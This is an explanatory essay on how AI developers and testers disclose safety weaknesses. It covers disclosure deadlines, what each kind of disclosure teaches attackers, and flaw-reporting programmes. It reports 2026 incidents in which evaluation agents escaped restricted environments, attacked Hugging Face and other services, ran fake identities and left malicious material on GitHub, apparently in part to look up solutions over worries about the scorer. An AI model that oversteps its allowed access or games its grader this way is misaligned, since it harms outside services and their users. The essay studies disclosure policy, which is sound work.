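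Keeping even a small detail secret can be useful. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that layered safeguards can stop most existing attacks but that attackers can still defeat them, and they advise developers not to reveal which layer refused a request. This does little harm to honest users, though it may make a mistaken refusal harder to understand. Developers can still share such information with outside testers under an agreement, as Anthropic did when it let CAISI and AISI see its classifier scores.

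### The costs of keeping quiet

A company that keeps a weakness private may neglect to fix it. Anderson writes that, in his long experience, security companies kept quiet about flaws and patched them only under pressure, such as television coverage. A patch could undermine a company's claims of complete protection, or assurances that managers had given their own bosses. His team once gave a company nine months' notice before publishing, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

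A fixed deadline is a compromise between immediate publication and indefinite secrecy. Suppose a developer needs 30 days to repair a weakness, and attackers have a 1% chance each day of discovering it for themselves. The chance that they find it before the repair is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

Publishing a weakness on the first day would tell attackers about it immediately. But if the developer took nine months to repair it, the chance that attackers would find it on their own would rise to roughly 93%. Keeping the weakness secret until a deadline gives the developer time to repair it and a reason to use that time. A deadline works less well when no repair is possible, as with an open-weight model, because it then only determines when attackers find out.

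Attempts to enforce silence can also draw attention to a weakness. In February 2003, Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting flaws in cash-machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. The researchers published their attacks just before a court hearing on the matter, and their technical report was soon downloaded more than 110,000 times.

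Outsiders may also find problems that a company's own testers miss. Anderson thinks security testing works much better when the testers are hostile, and that evaluators paid by the seller are often far less effective than the people who attack a product after its release, such as students and competitors who would like to see it fail. Outsiders can also check a company's reasoning, as METR did with Anthropic's claims about automated research. METR needed unpublished material, so good outside checking doesn't always require publication, but the company does have to give someone access. Publication allows checks by people the company would never have thought to invite.

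Secrecy can leave victims unaware that they need to protect themselves. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. Secrecy can also prevent other developers from learning about a shared fault, like the one in Irregular's test environment.

But a public warning doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. AISI's tests went wrong only days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, so AISI may have had too little time to change its methods. OpenAI's first statement also described models escaping from a restricted environment, so a tester that had deliberately given its agents internet access could have not realized that the statement applied to its own work. An explanation of how the agents chose outside targets would probably have been more useful to AISI than a warning about the flaws they used to get out.

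Publication also makes it harder for a developer to overrate itself, though its first account may still be flattering. In its July statement, OpenAI said its benchmarks ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report revealed warning signs going back to May. OpenAI may not have pieced this together by July, but it had promised a technical report, so it had to return to the subject after the initial attention had passed.

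### From an announcement to a working jailbreak

A developer doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The main kinds of information, listed roughly from least to most useful to an attacker, are:

| What the developer releases | What outsiders can do with it | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| That it ran a test | Ask for the results and compare its promises with its practice | Almost nothing |
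| Scores | Follow changes between models and challenge the method | Which models are worth trying |
| Decisions about thresholds | Check whether the safeguards match the danger | Roughly how much help the model could give |
| Kinds of weakness | Look for the same problem in other systems | Where to start looking |
| Working examples | Reproduce the result and test a repair | A method that works until somebody blocks it |

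Which disclosures help attackers most depends on the circumstances. A score that ranks models by how readily they help terrorists could be more useful to an attacker than a statement of whether each model crossed a threshold, because the score could identify the most compliant model. A vague description of an unfixed weakness could be more dangerous than a working example of an attack, which may be nearly harmless once the developer has blocked it and related attacks.

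Publishing that a test took place gives attackers almost nothing, but it doesn't help outsiders much either. NIST's count of CAISI's evaluations, for instance, doesn't show whether any model did badly. Publishing scores and threshold decisions is much more informative and usually adds little danger, because attackers still have to get past the safeguards. For most findings, a developer would need a strong reason to withhold the scores and threshold decisions.

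Whether to publish the kinds of weakness that testers find is a harder question. Anthropic's account of what CAISI and AISI found described attacks that used ciphers or split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces, but it didn't include working prompts. Other developers could use the account to look for similar weaknesses, and attackers probably knew these general tricks already. The account was also far more convincing than a statement that the testers had been helpful. Developers have less reason to publish working examples, since the company and a few trusted testers can fix the weaknesses. But the people who check the fixes need those examples, because otherwise they have to take the developer's word.

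### Who hears first

Researchers should first report a weakness to whoever can act on it, which for a jailbreak in a served model is normally the developer. If the same prompt works on several companies' models, they need to tell all of the companies, preferably at the same time, because one company's fix could alert attackers to the weakness in the other models.

The developer should warn people already in danger at once, even if the investigation is unfinished. A company whose passwords have leaked can change them before anyone knows how the attacker got in. If the danger comes from a capability that many models share, the developer should also warn those who run defences outside the model, such as DNA suppliers. The public can usually wait for the details until the weakness is fixed or a deadline passes, but may need a general warning sooner.

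Governments can combine a company's finding with information the company lacks, and they can contact other possible victims. But they don't always want a weakness fixed. Anderson says the US government preferred to hear first about vulnerabilities in some products, so that its police or intelligence agencies could exploit them for a while. A government with both a testing institute and a hacking agency would have a similar conflict over a flaw its testers found. Telling the developer at the same time as the government reduces the danger that the government will withhold the finding.

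Longpre and colleagues (March 2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI lags far behind software security in handling reports of flaws. They propose a standard reporting form and rules for researchers. They also propose that companies run broad reporting programmes, with legal protection for people who test in good faith. Because jailbreaks often work on more than one company's models, they want better ways to pass a report to everyone it affects.

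Legal protection matters because a researcher looking for jailbreaks may be breaking the company's terms of use. Someone who expects to lose their account or face legal action has less reason to report a flaw. But a promise of protection could give an attacker an excuse, which is one reason to combine it with rules about what testers may do and how they must handle dangerous answers.

The European Commission's later code of practice commits companies that sign it to report serious incidents to regulators. These reports come after something has gone wrong, whereas Longpre and colleagues want people to report flaws before anyone is harmed.

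### How OpenAI and AISI disclosed their incidents

The incidents of July 2026 show how two organisations handled these choices when their own tests had gone wrong:

| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Activity against outsiders ended | 13 July, at Hugging Face | 28 July |
| Tester recognised what had happened | 20 July | 28 July |
| First public statement | 21 July | 4 August |
| Told before the public | Hugging Face | GitHub |
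| Full technical report | 26 August | With the first statement |
| Withheld | The agents' instructions, code and the name of one affected service | The names of the project, people and accounts |

OpenAI went public a day after it connected its agents with the attack, while AISI took a week, going by Cyber Daily's date of 4 August for its announcement. Counting from the end of the activity, the delays were almost the same, at eight days for OpenAI and seven for AISI, because OpenAI had taken about a week to make the connection.

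OpenAI also had more reason than AISI to publish quickly. Hugging Face had already announced an attack by an unknown party, so while OpenAI stayed silent, Hugging Face and its customers might have prepared for the wrong threat. AISI's agents had left malicious material on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and publishing before it was removed could have led people to it. AISI told GitHub first and worked with it to remove the material and notify the users whom the agent had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, GitHub suspended the agent's account.

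Private communication was essential to OpenAI's discovery. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package store and the account where the agents had kept the files. The two companies worked out that they were investigating the same attack without having to publish these details.

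OpenAI then released the details in stages. On 28 July it added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services in the attack, and a few accounts in other evaluations, and that it was notifying the services' owners. Staff described the message board at a security conference on 5 August. The 37-page technical report followed three weeks later, on the same day as a 91-page independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research. This gave defenders some information early, but outsiders had to judge the incident from incomplete information for more than a month.

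OpenAI also revised its explanation of the agents' motives during this time. Like the July statement, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names looking up solutions as a main cause, but it adds the agents' worries about the scorer, to which METR and Redwood gave more weight. An early statement is bound to contain mistakes, and readers could compare OpenAI's revised account with the independent report.

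AISI's first statement was slower but much more complete. It came with a technical report and acknowledged the faults in AISI's instructions and monitoring. The report, which Willison quotes, follows the worst run for 34.5 hours and includes messages from the agent's fake identities. AISI replaced the names of people and accounts with labels and didn't name the software project. This protected people who had never agreed to take part, without hiding what the agent did. A determined reader might still have been able to identify the project from its public discussions, at least until GitHub removed the material.

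OpenAI's omissions are harder to justify. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the technical report omits the instructions OpenAI gave its agents, and that the company didn't respond when asked about this. She also notes that the report has no code, unlike Hugging Face's account, and leaves out the agents' messages that staff had shown at the conference. OpenAI did print some of those messages in its summary the same day. Leaving out the code was reasonable, because OpenAI had described the attacks in words and worked with JFrog on patches.

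The instructions, by contrast, would be of very little use to an attacker, especially since ExploitGym comes with standard templates that companies can use unchanged. But they could have been one of the most useful parts of the report for other testers. In OpenAI's later experiments, a model attacked outside systems far less often when it had the fuller set-up of a product, including its instructions. Without the original wording, outsiders can't tell whether the agents ignored a clear limit or never received one.
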